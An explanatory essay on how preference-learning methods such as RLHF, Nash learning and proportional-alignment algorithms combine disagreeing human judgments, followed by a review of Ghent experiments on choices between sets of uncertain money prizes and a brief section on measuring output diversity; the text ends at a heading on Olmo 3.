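A developer who collects judgments from many people has to combine them into one output distribution, even where people disagree. For each pair of responses, the data give the share of people who prefer one to the other. Some training objectives favor the response or mix of responses that majorities support. Others are meant to make the model give each answer in proportion to the number of people who want it, which requires information that the pairwise shares often don't contain.

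### What one reward does with disagreement

Bradley-Terry fitting treats a population as one person who chooses inconsistently. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the result of this fitting in an ideal case, where every response has its own score and the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair. The fitted scores then rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, which come from a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

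At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as the observed averages.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two, so including green changes the winner even though everyone ranks it below red.

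Borda scores favour responses that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Many developers replace the share of people who prefer each response in a pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The scores then rank responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which is the Copeland rule, and blue comes first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and show that ordinary fitting has the same effect if only one person labels each pair. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

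The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because a single label may not match the majority's view. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair of colours, blue wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time and red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is an output distribution that no other distribution beats by majority. Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, minus the share who prefer y to x. A distribution π is a maximal lottery if, for every distribution π′,

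Σ π(x) · π′(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0.

In other words, π has a win rate of at least one half against every rival. Checking the rivals that always give the same response is enough, because π's win rate against a rival that mixes responses is an average of its win rates against each of those responses. A maximal lottery always exists, even though win rates between models can form cycles.

Suppose a third of the population ranks three responses abc from best to worst, a third ranks them bca, and a third ranks them cab. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so each majority's margin is one third. A maximal lottery must meet three conditions:

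- Against b, it gains when it gives a and loses when it gives c, so π(a) ≥ π(c).
- Against c, it gains when it gives b and loses when it gives a, so π(b) ≥ π(a).
- Against a, it gains when it gives c and loses when it gives b, so π(c) ≥ π(b).

All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the model should give each response a third of the time. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are also equal here, but that gives every distribution the same expected reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance differences during training would probably push the model towards one response.

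Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards a maximal lottery, which is an equilibrium of a game between two models. Each model does better when more people prefer its response to the other's, and at equilibrium neither can do better by changing its distribution of responses. The method needs only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair, not a score for each response.

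If one response wins a majority against every other, as blue does in the colour example, the maximal lottery always gives that response. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the rule also has two practical advantages. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't affect how often the model gives the other responses, and irrelevant alternatives such as green don't change the outcome.

The drawback is that if 51% of people prefer a to b, the model always gives a, because giving b at all lowers its win rate against a model that always gives a. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF without a penalty gives the same result, and that the model switches from always giving a to always giving b if the share who prefer a falls from just above 50% to just below. In practice, developers keep the model close to a reference model. If they set a fixed limit on the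 KL divergence, a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same model, because both push a's probability as high as the limit allows.

Maximal lotteries can also be manipulated. Kim and colleagues describe three groups, each with its own favourite and no preference between the other two responses. The first group makes up 5/12 of the population, the second 3/12 and the third 4/12. If everyone answers honestly, the first group's favourite wins. If the third group pretends to prefer the second response to the first, the majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery picks the third group's favourite half the time. As the three groups approach equal size, that probability approaches 100%, though the third group is only a third of the population.

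### Axioms for matching preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose that a model's probabilities should reflect how many people prefer each response. In their simplest case, three people prefer one response and two prefer another. A model that always gives the majority's choice ignores two of the five people, so they suggest giving the responses 60% and 40% of the time. They use three axioms to extend this idea to more than two responses.

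**Preference matching** applies when some distribution p satisfies

p(x) / p(y) = (share who prefer x to y) / (share who prefer y to x)

for every pair. The axiom requires the model to use that distribution. Such a distribution exists exactly when the shares fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and p(x) is then proportional to exp(r(x)). The three-way cycle has no such distribution, because Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce a cycle.

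**Preference equivalence** requires equal probabilities for responses whose positions in the population's rankings are symmetrical. Xiao and colleagues' definition, read literally, makes any two responses equivalent, because it treats two collections of rankings as the same whenever relabelling the responses turns one into the other. A sensible version requires the relabelling to leave the collection unchanged. In the cycle, replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a only changes which group holds which ranking, so each response should have a probability of one third.

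The **group preference matching** axiom applies to a population divided into groups whose preferences each fit the Bradley-Terry model. It requires the model's distribution over responses to equal the average of the groups' matching distributions, weighted by group size.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted scores r satisfy the first two axioms if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r). Standard RLHF may not preserve those probabilities, because its KL-regularised optimum also depends on the reference model. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses, with a weight of exactly 1, does preserve them. The fitted scores don't always satisfy the third axiom.

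A suitable division into groups always exists, because each person can be a separate group. One person's strict ranking is the limit of Bradley-Terry models whose scores move increasingly far apart, and in that limit the top response has probability 1. Averaging over people then gives each response a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first.

Different suitable divisions can lead to different distributions, although the first version of the paper also states that they all lead to the same one. Suppose half the population ranks three responses in the order a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. The population splits evenly on every pair, so it fits a Bradley-Terry model with equal scores, and the matching distribution gives each response a probability of 1/3. Treating each person as a separate group instead gives probabilities of 1/2 for a, 0 for b and 1/2 for c.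 The proof assumes that a group's matching distribution is the average of its members' distributions, which isn't true here.

The third axiom therefore needs a rule for choosing the groups. The obvious rule is to treat each person as a separate group, and Xiao and colleagues suggest using the shares of first choices as an approximation. But the third axiom then conflicts with the first, which requires b to have a probability of one third in this example.

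### Pairwise judgments don't reveal first choices

Matching first choices requires knowing what people rank first, and pairwise shares may not contain this information. Every pair splits evenly in the population above, and also in a population where half the people rank the responses bac and the other half cab. But b is the first choice of half the people in the second population and of nobody in the first.

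A developer who knows only the shares can't distinguish these populations, however much pairwise data they collect. Any method based on the shares produces the same distribution for both populations, so it can't match first choices in both.

The same argument limits how close a method can come to giving every group its proportional share. Suppose half the people rank n responses in some order and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly whatever the order, so the method always produces the same distribution. That distribution must give some response a probability of at most 1/n, although half the population may rank that response first. So no method can guarantee every group more than 2/n of its proportional share, which is 2% with a hundred responses. Kim and colleagues also report this limit.

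A developer can avoid the problem by asking people to pick their favourite from a short list of survey answers. But a first choice among all possible texts means little, because two people who want the same answer may prefer slightly different wordings.

### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues look for the best approximation to first-choice shares that pairwise data allow. They require four axioms:

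- Monotonicity: if a response moves up in someone's ranking and nothing else changes, its probability must not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers x to y, the model must give x at least as often as y.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability must be at least some positive fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the population's preferences.
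- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences must not be able to make the model always give its favourite, unless the group is the whole population.

The fourth axiom also requires that a smaller group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

Their algorithm starts from an upper limit on each response's share of first choices. If 60% of people prefer y to x, at most 40% can rank x first. The limit u(x) is therefore the lowest share of support that x gets against any other response. The model then gives each response with probability

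π(x) = u(x) / Σ u(y).

With two responses, the limits equal the two groups' shares, so if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, the model gives those responses 51% and 49% of the time. In the three-way cycle, each response has a limit of one third. Because first-choice shares must add up to 1, each must equal one third, so in this case the pairwise data determine the shares exactly.

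In general, each response gets at least 1/Σu(y) of its proportional share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the data. When judgments split evenly on every pair of n responses, every limit is one half and the guarantee is 2/n, the highest possible.

Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. This bound is loose for small groups, since it allows a group with a 10% share to reach 55%. In the example with three groups, the algorithm stays well below the bound. The third group's false answers raise its favourite's probability from about 32% to 34%, whereas under maximal lotteries they raise it from 0% to 50%.

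The next table compares the methods when there is no penalty for deviating from the reference model. The colour column uses the five people who chose among red, green and blue.

| Method | 51% prefer a, 49% prefer b | Three-way cycle | Colours | Half abc, half cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fitted reward | Always a | Any mix | Always red | Any mix |
| Maximal lottery | Always a | One third each | Always blue | Any mix |
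| Probabilities proportional to exp(r) | 51% a, 49% b | One third each | 51% red, 38% blue, 11% green | One third each |
| First-choice shares | 51% a, 49% b | One third each | 60% blue, 40% red | Half a, half c |
| Kim and colleagues' algorithm | 51% a, 49% b | One third each | 60% blue, 40% red | One third each |

No method can satisfy both proportional alignment and the majority principle, which requires a response that beats every other by majority to always win. In a 51 to 49 split, a model that follows the majority principle never gives the response the smaller group prefers. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses with higher limits. At its extreme, the model always gives the response with the highest limit, which satisfies the majority principle.

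They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, measuring how often people preferred a method's recommendation to a film chosen at random. RLHF won 78% of these comparisons and Nash learning 77%, but both left some groups with nothing. The proportional version won only 60%, but gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share.

The algorithm has a serious weakness in how it handles paraphrases, which Kim and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose 70% of people want answer a and 30% want answer b. If each answer has one wording, the model gives b 30% of the time. Now suppose a has 98 wordings that people like equally well. People split evenly between any two of these wordings, so each has a limit of one half, while b's limit is still 0.3. The model then gives b only about 0.6% of the time. To prevent this, the developer has to group the wordings before applying the algorithm.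 Halpern and colleagues observe that exact copies are often easy to merge, but responses that differ slightly are harder to merge.

### Should a model match its users?

Matching a population's answers usually lowers average satisfaction. Suppose 70% of users want answer a and 30% want answer b, and a user is satisfied only by the answer they want. A model that always gives a satisfies 70% of users. A model that matches the population satisfies

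0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

on average. With two answers, the loss is never more than 12.5 percentage points, which happens when the split is 75 to 25. It can be much worse when tastes are scattered. If 10% of users want one answer and each of the other 900 answers has 0.1% of users, always giving the popular answer satisfies 10% of users, but matching satisfies only about 1%.

Matching the distribution of people's answers therefore needs a justification other than average satisfaction. Sorensen and colleagues call this matching distributional pluralism and distinguish it from Overton pluralism. It makes most sense when the user wants the distribution itself, as when a researcher uses a model to simulate a survey. If the model always gave the majority's answer, the simulated survey would wrongly show 100% agreement.

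For ordinary users, the case for matching first choices has to rest on fairness. The arguments here are inferences, apart from Xiao and colleagues' point about ignoring the minority and Kim and colleagues' point about sudden switches. Matching first choices is like drawing one person from the population at random and giving that person's favourite answer, so everyone has the same chance of deciding. It also means the model still sometimes gives minority answers. This matters more for a model that talks to millions of people than for a single adviser, because a model that always gives answer a could make answer b hard to find.

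Matching also follows from a particular way of valuing each group's chance of getting its answer. If the model gives a with probability p, then

0.7·log p + 0.3·log(1 − p)

is highest when p is exactly 0.7. On this measure, doubling a group's chance is equally valuable whether it starts at 1% or 40%, and leaving any group with no chance is infinitely bad. A developer who cares only about whichever group has the lower chance would instead give each answer half the time, which satisfies 50% of users on average. Matching is therefore a compromise between average satisfaction and equality between the groups, and the item judgments don't say which compromise is right.

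A different argument for matching the population's split applies when a user sees two independent samples. As in the earlier 60 to 40 example, matching the split gives the best chance that at least one sample is the answer the user wants. Here it satisfies 79% of users, while always giving answer a satisfies only 70%. This result is specific to two answers and two samples.

The main objection is that a random draw doesn't depend on who is asking. Under matching, 42% of users get the answer the other group wanted, and users in the minority get the wrong answer 70% of the time. A model that can ask or infer what users want could satisfy nearly all of them. An Overton response that presents both answers might also do better, provided users don't mind reading both.

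Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for majority rule instead, because they think a model should give the answer most people prefer when there is one. Their argument is most convincing when the question is factual. If 30% of people prefer a false medical claim, fairness to them isn't a good reason to make the claim in 30% of replies.

Disagreement can also come from mistakes. A 70 to 30 split might mean that 30% of people want b, or that everyone wants a but picks b by accident 30% of the time. In the second case, matching would reproduce the mistakes. That case is plausible for subtle comparisons, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their answer when they judged a pair again.

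### How much average satisfaction is lost

Even if a developer wants only to maximise average satisfaction, item judgments may not be enough. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion:

distortion = (best possible average utility) / (average utility that the method achieves).

A distortion of 2 means users get half the average utility they could have had. The researchers take the worst case over all populations. They also assume unlimited data, so the loss doesn't come from having too few judgments.

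In their model, each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley-Terry model with scores of s·u, where s measures how sharply people choose. If s is 5, a user who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.)

The loss arises because the choice probabilities level off as the gap in utility grows. Suppose s is 5 and 19% of users value response a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and b at 0.1. The first group almost always picks a, and the second picks b 62% of the time, so b wins about 50.5% of all comparisons. Without a penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give b, for an average utility of 0.081. Always giving a would produce 0.19.

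A better method wouldn't always avoid this. If the first group's share rises to about 19.9%, users split evenly between a and b. Now suppose there are a hundred responses. The smaller group values one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, while the larger group values that one at 0 and the rest at 0.1. Users split evenly on every pair, so the comparisons don't show which response the smaller group values. Any method must give at least one response a probability of 1% or less. If that is the response the smaller group values, its average value across users is about 2.4 times the average value users get from the method.

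Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)).

This is about 2.5 when s is 5 and close to s/2 when s is large. The next table gives their results for large s.

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | With a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
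| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Grows at least exponentially with s, and can be unlimited |

The unlimited case arises when the two responses in a comparison are not chosen independently. Nash learning's guarantee holds no matter how people's utilities vary or which reference model is used.

These results are a strong argument for Nash learning over RLHF if the aim is a guarantee about average satisfaction. They don't show that RLHF usually does worse, since a worst-case population may be very different from real users. Nash learning can also be unfair to minorities. In the 70 to 30 example, it reaches the best possible average by giving 30% of users nothing they want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses this by extending the guarantee to every group in a collection specified in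 advance.

Collecting single comparisons from more people can't reduce the worst-case loss, because the proofs already assume unlimited data. Under this model, asking the same people to judge the same pairs many times could reduce it. Someone who picks b over a in 62% of comparisons cares much less about the difference than someone who picks a over b in 99%, but the developer can see this only by keeping each person's answers separate.

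## Experiments in which people choose between sets

Participants in a series of experiments at Ghent University almost certainly ranked the items the same way, because the items were sums of money, but they disagreed about which sets were better. One choice was between €27 for certain and a gamble that would pay either €40 or €19, with unknown chances. Of the 131 people who saw this choice twice, 49 took the €27 both times and 51 took the gamble both times.

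The experiments also tested most of the axioms from the theory of complete uncertainty. People nearly always followed dominance, but many violated independence.

### A container of a hundred tickets

Vrijdags ran two online experiments, published in 2013, with 101 and 131 participants. The instructions described each set as a container of a hundred tickets. For {28, 17}, some tickets had "28" printed on them and the rest had "17", but participants didn't know how many of each. One ticket, drawn at random, would determine the prize in euros.

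Participants had to pick one of two sets and couldn't declare a tie. They made 55 such choices in the first experiment and 33 in the second, then made all of them again with the two sets in the opposite order. Ten randomly selected participants would play one of their chosen lotteries for real money. In *From Uniform Expected Utility to Uniform Rank-Dependent Utility*, Vrijdags and Marchant (2015) used the same task with 193 people and 33 pairs of sets.

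### Separating preferences from errors

People sometimes click the wrong answer or change their minds about a close choice. Both papers therefore use the true-and-error model, which Birnbaum also used to reanalyse Butler and Pogrebna's gambles. It assumes that each person truly prefers one of the two sets, F or S, and reports the wrong one with probability e each time. If p is the share of people who truly prefer S, then

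P(S both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

P(F, then S) = P(S, then F) = e(1 − e).

The chance of switching depends only on the error rate e, so researchers can estimate e from the number of people who switch. For example, when people chose twice between {29, 3} and {28, 27, 2}, 12 chose the first set both times, 60 chose the second both times and 29 switched. Under the model, the estimated error rate is 17.6% and an estimated 86.5% of people truly prefer the second set, although only 74% of all the answers were for it.

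The correction can be large, so the assumptions behind it matter. The model treats errors as independent, but participants may have remembered their earlier answers. It also doesn't allow for indifference, so someone who picks at random because they don't care looks like someone who makes many errors. Birnbaum's later experiment in *dominance and transitivity* presented each choice four times to 220 people, and its analysis allowed two error rates per choice.

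### Averages against best and worst outcomes

Three choices in the first experiment distinguished between three kinds of rule. Rules such as minmax and leximin compare the worst outcomes first, and rules such as maxmin and leximax compare the best outcomes first. Uniform expected utility ranks sets by average utility. Its predictions below assume that every euro adds the same utility.

| Choice | Worst outcome first | Best outcome first | Average | Estimated true preference |
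|---|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 5} or {7, 1} | {6, 5} | {7, 1} | {6, 5} | 97% for {6, 5} |
| {25, 20} or {21} | {21} | {25, 20} | {25, 20} | 95% for {25, 20} |
| {29, 3} or {28, 27, 2} | {29, 3} | {29, 3} | {28, 27, 2} | 87% for {28, 27, 2} |

An estimated 82.1% of participants had all three preferences that averages predict. Only 3.8% fitted the rules that start from the worst outcome, and 2.3% fitted those that start from the best.

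The last choice is the most damaging to the axiomatic theory. Nearly nine in ten people chose {28, 27, 2} over {29, 3}, even though {29, 3} has both a better best outcome and a better worst outcome. Every transitive ranking that satisfies dominance and independence, even an incomplete one, must put {29, 3} at least as high as {28, 27, 2}.

Vrijdags points out that someone who compared the proportions of high and low amounts in each set would make the same three choices, so the choices don't prove that people calculate averages.

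### The axioms one at a time

Each percentage in the next table is the estimated share of people whose true preferences followed the axiom. Where the table lists several choices, people had to answer all of them consistently.

| Axiom | Choices | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | {28, 17} or {28, 17, 13}; {37, 28, 17} or {28, 17} | 97% |
| Simple dominance | {11} or {11, 10}; {11, 10} or {10} | 98% |
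| Simple top monotonicity | {29, 3} or {27, 3} | 100% |
| Simple bottom monotonicity | {20, 2} or {20, 1} | 100% |
| Neutrality | {15, 10} or {11}; {25, 15} or {24} | 8% |
| Bottom independence | {20} or {20, 18}; {20, 1} or {20, 18, 1} | 2% |
| Top independence | {4, 3} or {3}; {35, 4, 3} or {35, 3} | 48% |
| Disjoint independence | {100} or {95, 90}; {100, 10} or {95, 90, 10} | 6% |
| Monotone consistency | {20, 2} or {20, 1}; {20, 2, 1} or {20, 1} | 38% |
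| Robustness | {59, 5, 1} or {56, 5, 1}; {59, 5, 1} or {55, 5, 1}; {59, 5, 1} or {56, 55, 5, 1} | 4% |

Simple uncertainty aversion and simple uncertainty appeal described people's choices equally badly. About 94% of people preferred €24 for certain to {25, 15}, but 96% preferred {25, 15} to €16 for certain. Almost nobody was consistently cautious or adventurous, because the size of the possible gain and loss mattered.

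The choices that violated bottom and disjoint independence also violated ordinary independence, because people reversed their preferences instead of merely becoming indifferent. Nearly everyone preferred {20} to {20, 18}, but nearly everyone also preferred {20, 18, 1} to {20, 1}. Ranking sets by their average predicts this reversal.

A single well-designed test can show that people don't always follow an axiom, but the low percentages don't show how often people break these axioms in general. Vrijdags chose most of the sets to provoke violations and, for each axiom, reported in detail only the test that produced the most. The raw data include tests that produced fewer. In one test of top independence, most people preferred {25, 20} to {21}, and when 80 and 75 were added to both sets, 38 people chose the larger set twice and only 22 chose the smaller one twice, even though the larger set's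 average was €50 and the smaller one's was about €59.

### Do middle outcomes matter?

Dominance and independence imply that people are indifferent between a set and the pair of its best and worst members, so adding 4 to {35, 3} should make no difference. An estimated 46% of people preferred {35, 4, 3}, and the other 54% preferred {35, 3}. If everyone had a strict preference, as the error model assumes, nobody's preferences matched this prediction.

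However, forced choice weakens this test, because people who were indifferent, as the lemma requires, would also have split about evenly. They would have switched half the time, and 35 of the 101 participants did switch, so as many as 70 could have been choosing at random, with the other 31 divided between the two sets. The 46% figure is therefore compatible with many people finding the sets equally good.

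The choice between {20, 1} and {20, 18, 1} is a much better test. The lemma also predicts a tie here, but 94 people chose the larger set both times, one chose the smaller set both times and six switched. At most a dozen or so could have been choosing at random. People clearly care about a middle outcome when it is close to the best one.

The preference for {35, 4, 3} is also hard to explain with uniform expected utility. The larger set averages €14 and the smaller one €19. The larger set has the higher average utility only if going from €3 to €4 adds more utility than going from €4 to €35. Vrijdags considers such extreme risk aversion implausible and suggests that some people like having more possible outcomes, as long as the added ones are no worse than the existing worst one.

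### A taste for more possible outcomes

Another pair of choices from the second experiment rules out risk aversion as an explanation. Of the 131 participants, 102 chose {40, 15} over a certain €20 both times, and 113 chose {40, 20, 15} over {40, 15} both times, so at least 84 did both. Under the error model, an estimated 89% of participants had both preferences. For them, adding an outcome that was worse than the set made the set better. No utilities can produce this pattern if the outcomes in each set are equally likely, because adding a value below the average always lowers the average.

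Of these people, 98% preferred {28, 17} to {28, 17, 13}, so they weren't adding up the amounts. They welcomed an extra outcome between the existing ones, but not one worse than both.

Vrijdags and Marchant tested this taste directly, using the two main axioms behind uniform expected utility. One axiom, Averaging, requires that when two sets A and B with no outcome in common are merged, the combined set is neither better than both nor worse than both. In each test, people compared A with B, and the combined set with each.

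| A and B | Average of A, B and the combined set | Followed Averaging | Preferred the combined set to both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {30, 23} and {27, 25} | €26.50, €26 and €26.25 | 20.9% | 72.9% |
| {70, 60, 20} and {55, 50, 45} | €50 in each case | 54.1% | 39.5% |
| {9, 7, 5} and {8, 6} | €7 in each case | 18.5% | 57.7% |
| {94, 25} and {45, 43, 32} | €59.50, €40 and €47.80 | 22.1% | 77.2% |

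In the first three tests the averages are equal or nearly so. Someone who ranked sets by their averages might therefore have used the number of outcomes just to break a tie. The last test doesn't allow that explanation. An estimated 66% of people preferred {94, 25} to {45, 43, 32} and then preferred the combined set to {94, 25}, although its average was nearly €12 lower. (The error model fitted this test only marginally, so the exact share is less certain.)

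Some participants preferred smaller sets. In the second test, about half preferred {55, 50, 45} to both {70, 60, 20} and the combined set, which could have left them with only €20. In the third test, 18% preferred the smaller set every time.

Restricted Independence, the other axiom, requires that adding the same outcomes to two sets of equal size doesn't change which one a person prefers. The tests started with a risky set and a safe one, such as {40, 1} and {11, 10}, and added the same high amounts to both, in this case 37, 25 and 22. In each test, between 65% and 81% of people followed the axiom. Nearly all the rest switched from the risky set to the safe one, perhaps because the 40 stood out less among other high amounts while the 1 was still the only very low one.

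That is far better than the result for ordinary independence. The sets differ between the tests, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier argument about sets of unequal size. Even so, Vrijdags and Marchant estimate that only 10% to 50% of people followed Restricted Independence in all four tests. The lower figure counts only those who never deviated in either round, and the upper figure is based on the number who followed it in two of the tests.

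### Weights that depend on rank

To explain these results, Vrijdags and Marchant propose uniform rank-dependent utility. It still scores a set by a weighted average of utilities, but an outcome's weight depends on its rank within the set and on how many outcomes there are:

V(A) = w₁·u(a₁) + w₂·u(a₂) + … + wₙ·u(aₙ),

where a₁ is the best outcome in A, aₙ is the worst, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give uniform expected utility. An optimist puts more weight on the best outcomes and a pessimist more on the worst.

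Suppose each outcome gets three times the weight of the next lower one, and utility equals the amount in euros. In {94, 25}, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so the set scores 76.75. {45, 43, 32} scores about 43.5. The combined set {94, 45, 43, 32, 25} scores about 77.2, which is more than either part, as most people's choices require. It scores higher than {94, 25} because the weight of the worst outcome drops from a quarter to less than 1%, while the best outcome still has about two thirds.

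Only some weights satisfy dominance. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for pairs and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for sets of three, {10, 1} scores 8.2 and {11, 10, 1} scores 3.8, although dominance requires that adding a new best outcome improve the set. Vrijdags and Marchant derive the exact restrictions on the weights that prevent this.

With the same threefold weights and a utility function that levels off as amounts grow, the rule predicts the most common pattern in 20 of 23 tests from the three experiments. That is a good fit for one set of parameters applied to everyone, but the parameters were chosen to fit the same data, and the rule is more flexible than the alternatives. Research on lotteries with known probabilities usually finds extra weight on the worst outcome and somewhat less on the best, so a strong tilt towards the best outcomes is unusual.

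The tilt may not be needed for every result. A person who gives the best outcome half the weight in both pairs and sets of three, and splits the other half equally among the rest, scores {35, 4, 3} at 19.25 and {35, 3} at 19, because the added 4 takes its weight entirely from the 3. In a simpler scheme, each outcome's weight is a constant multiple of the weight of the next one down. If utility equals euros, that multiple would have to exceed 31 for the person to prefer {35, 4, 3}.

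Either way, predicting these choices takes utilities and a set of weights for each size of set, not just an item ranking.

### Transitivity and forced answers

The participants' choices mostly satisfied the dominance condition of Kannai and Peleg's theorem and violated its independence condition, and they seem to have satisfied its transitivity condition. Vrijdags and Marchant report that most people's choices were transitive in Vrijdags's 2010 experiment, which tested transitivity for sets of money amounts. In the 2013 paper, Vrijdags more cautiously suspects that a realistic model of such choices has to be transitive.

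Related experiments that allow for errors support the same conclusion, though they don't use sets with unknown probabilities. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) found that transitive models could account for participants' choices between lotteries. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* (2011) found no substantial or systematic violations of transitivity when people evaluated health states, so the result isn't limited to money.

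Group results can hide a few people with cyclic preferences. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions, enough to estimate one person's preferences and error rates separately. The Ghent participants saw each choice only twice, which is too few for this.

The Ghent experiments can't test completeness, because participants had to choose even if they had no idea which set was better. This is a serious gap because an incomplete ranking can satisfy both dominance and independence. Gerasimou (2021) compared forced with free choice in a laboratory experiment without risk, and let people select several options from a menu. This made it possible to try to distinguish preferring one option from finding two equally good or being unable to decide.

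*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) studied choices under uncertainty and found some choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain. It attributes people's deliberate randomising to indifference, a wish to hedge and an inability to rank the options. Some of the Ghent participants who switched between two sets may also have had no preference between them. Incomplete preferences wouldn't reconcile the results with independence, though, because almost everyone who reversed their preference after the 1 was added did so consistently.

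### From euros to model responses

Most participants were psychology students at one Belgian university, and at least three quarters of those in each experiment were women. The possible payoffs ranged from €0 to €100, so nobody could lose money. Any single answer was also unlikely to affect a participant's payoff. In the 2015 experiment, the chance of a particular answer being used was about 1 in 1,300, assuming that each of a person's 66 answers was equally likely to be drawn to determine the lottery played. None of the sets contained text or outputs from a language model.

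Using money instead of text affects the results because printed amounts show how much better one outcome is than another. This makes averaging easy and gives people an obvious reason to ignore neutrality. Someone comparing sets of medical answers would have to judge those differences without such numbers. Vrijdags suspects that strength of preference also matters for other outcomes, such as election candidates. It seems likely to matter for model responses too, but people might average them less consistently than they average euros.

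A replication with text could show people a few possible responses from each of two models, tell them they will receive only one response, and ask which model they would choose. *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, by Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard, presents a method for analysing comparisons between sets of items without assuming that preferences are transitive. The method learns how strongly a person prefers one set to another, and tries to use as few interactions between items as possible.

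A participant who chose {40, 20, 15} received at most one of those amounts, so a preference for more outcomes is not the same as a wish to see varied responses. The result may apply to users who get a single sampled reply, but it isn't evidence about users who read a list or choose among drafts.

### What violations imply for an axiom

An axiom can describe how people choose or how they ought to choose. The experiments are direct evidence about how people choose, and a developer who wants to predict which of two uncertain models users will pick should take the failure of independence seriously. Deciding whether people ought to satisfy independence requires an argument about reasons, because people can break a correct rule, as they do when they make mistakes in arithmetic.

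Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) discuss such an argument for transitivity. They quote Luce and Raiffa's observation that people who notice their own intransitive choices are willing to correct them, and describe the penalties for not doing so, such as being open to exploitation through a series of trades. The Ghent experiments didn't show participants their reversals and ask whether they wanted to revise them, so it is unclear whether people would be as willing to correct violations of independence.

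I doubt that most participants would revise their answers. Someone who prefers {20} to {20, 18} but {20, 18, 1} to {20, 1} can explain that the second choice depends on how likely the 1 is, and that it seems less likely when there are more alternatives. But the instructions gave no reason to think so. The container for {20, 18, 1} could have held 98 tickets marked "1". A defender of independence can fairly object that the participants replaced missing information with a count of the amounts listed.

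For language models, a developer can check by sampling whether the bad response really is rarer in the model with more kinds of response.

Using people's weights in a set-level reward would need a separate justification. In the weights that fitted the Ghent data, each response counts three times as much as the next worse one, so the worst of five possible responses contributes less than 1% of the score. Those weights may describe how students choose between small prizes, but they would be dangerous for scoring a medical assistant whose worst response could seriously harm someone.

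## Measurements on trained models

Post-training usually makes a model's responses better and less varied. Researchers have measured both effects many times, mostly with automatic scores. Few have asked people to judge whole sets of model outputs, as the Ghent experiments did with money.

### Measuring variety

To measure semantic diversity, researchers sample several responses to a prompt and use a separate model to turn each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The average distance between pairs of embeddings is 0 if the responses all mean the same thing and about 1 if they are unrelated. The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different responses. For example, 16 responses split evenly between two unrelated answers have an average distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 2.

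For maths and code, developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They sample n attempts, count the c successes and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@k scores a group of attempts by its best member, so it suits someone who can recognise a correct answer. It measures variety only indirectly, since a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100%. Variety matters when developers average over many problems. Suppose one model solves each problem on half of its attempts, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%.

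### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

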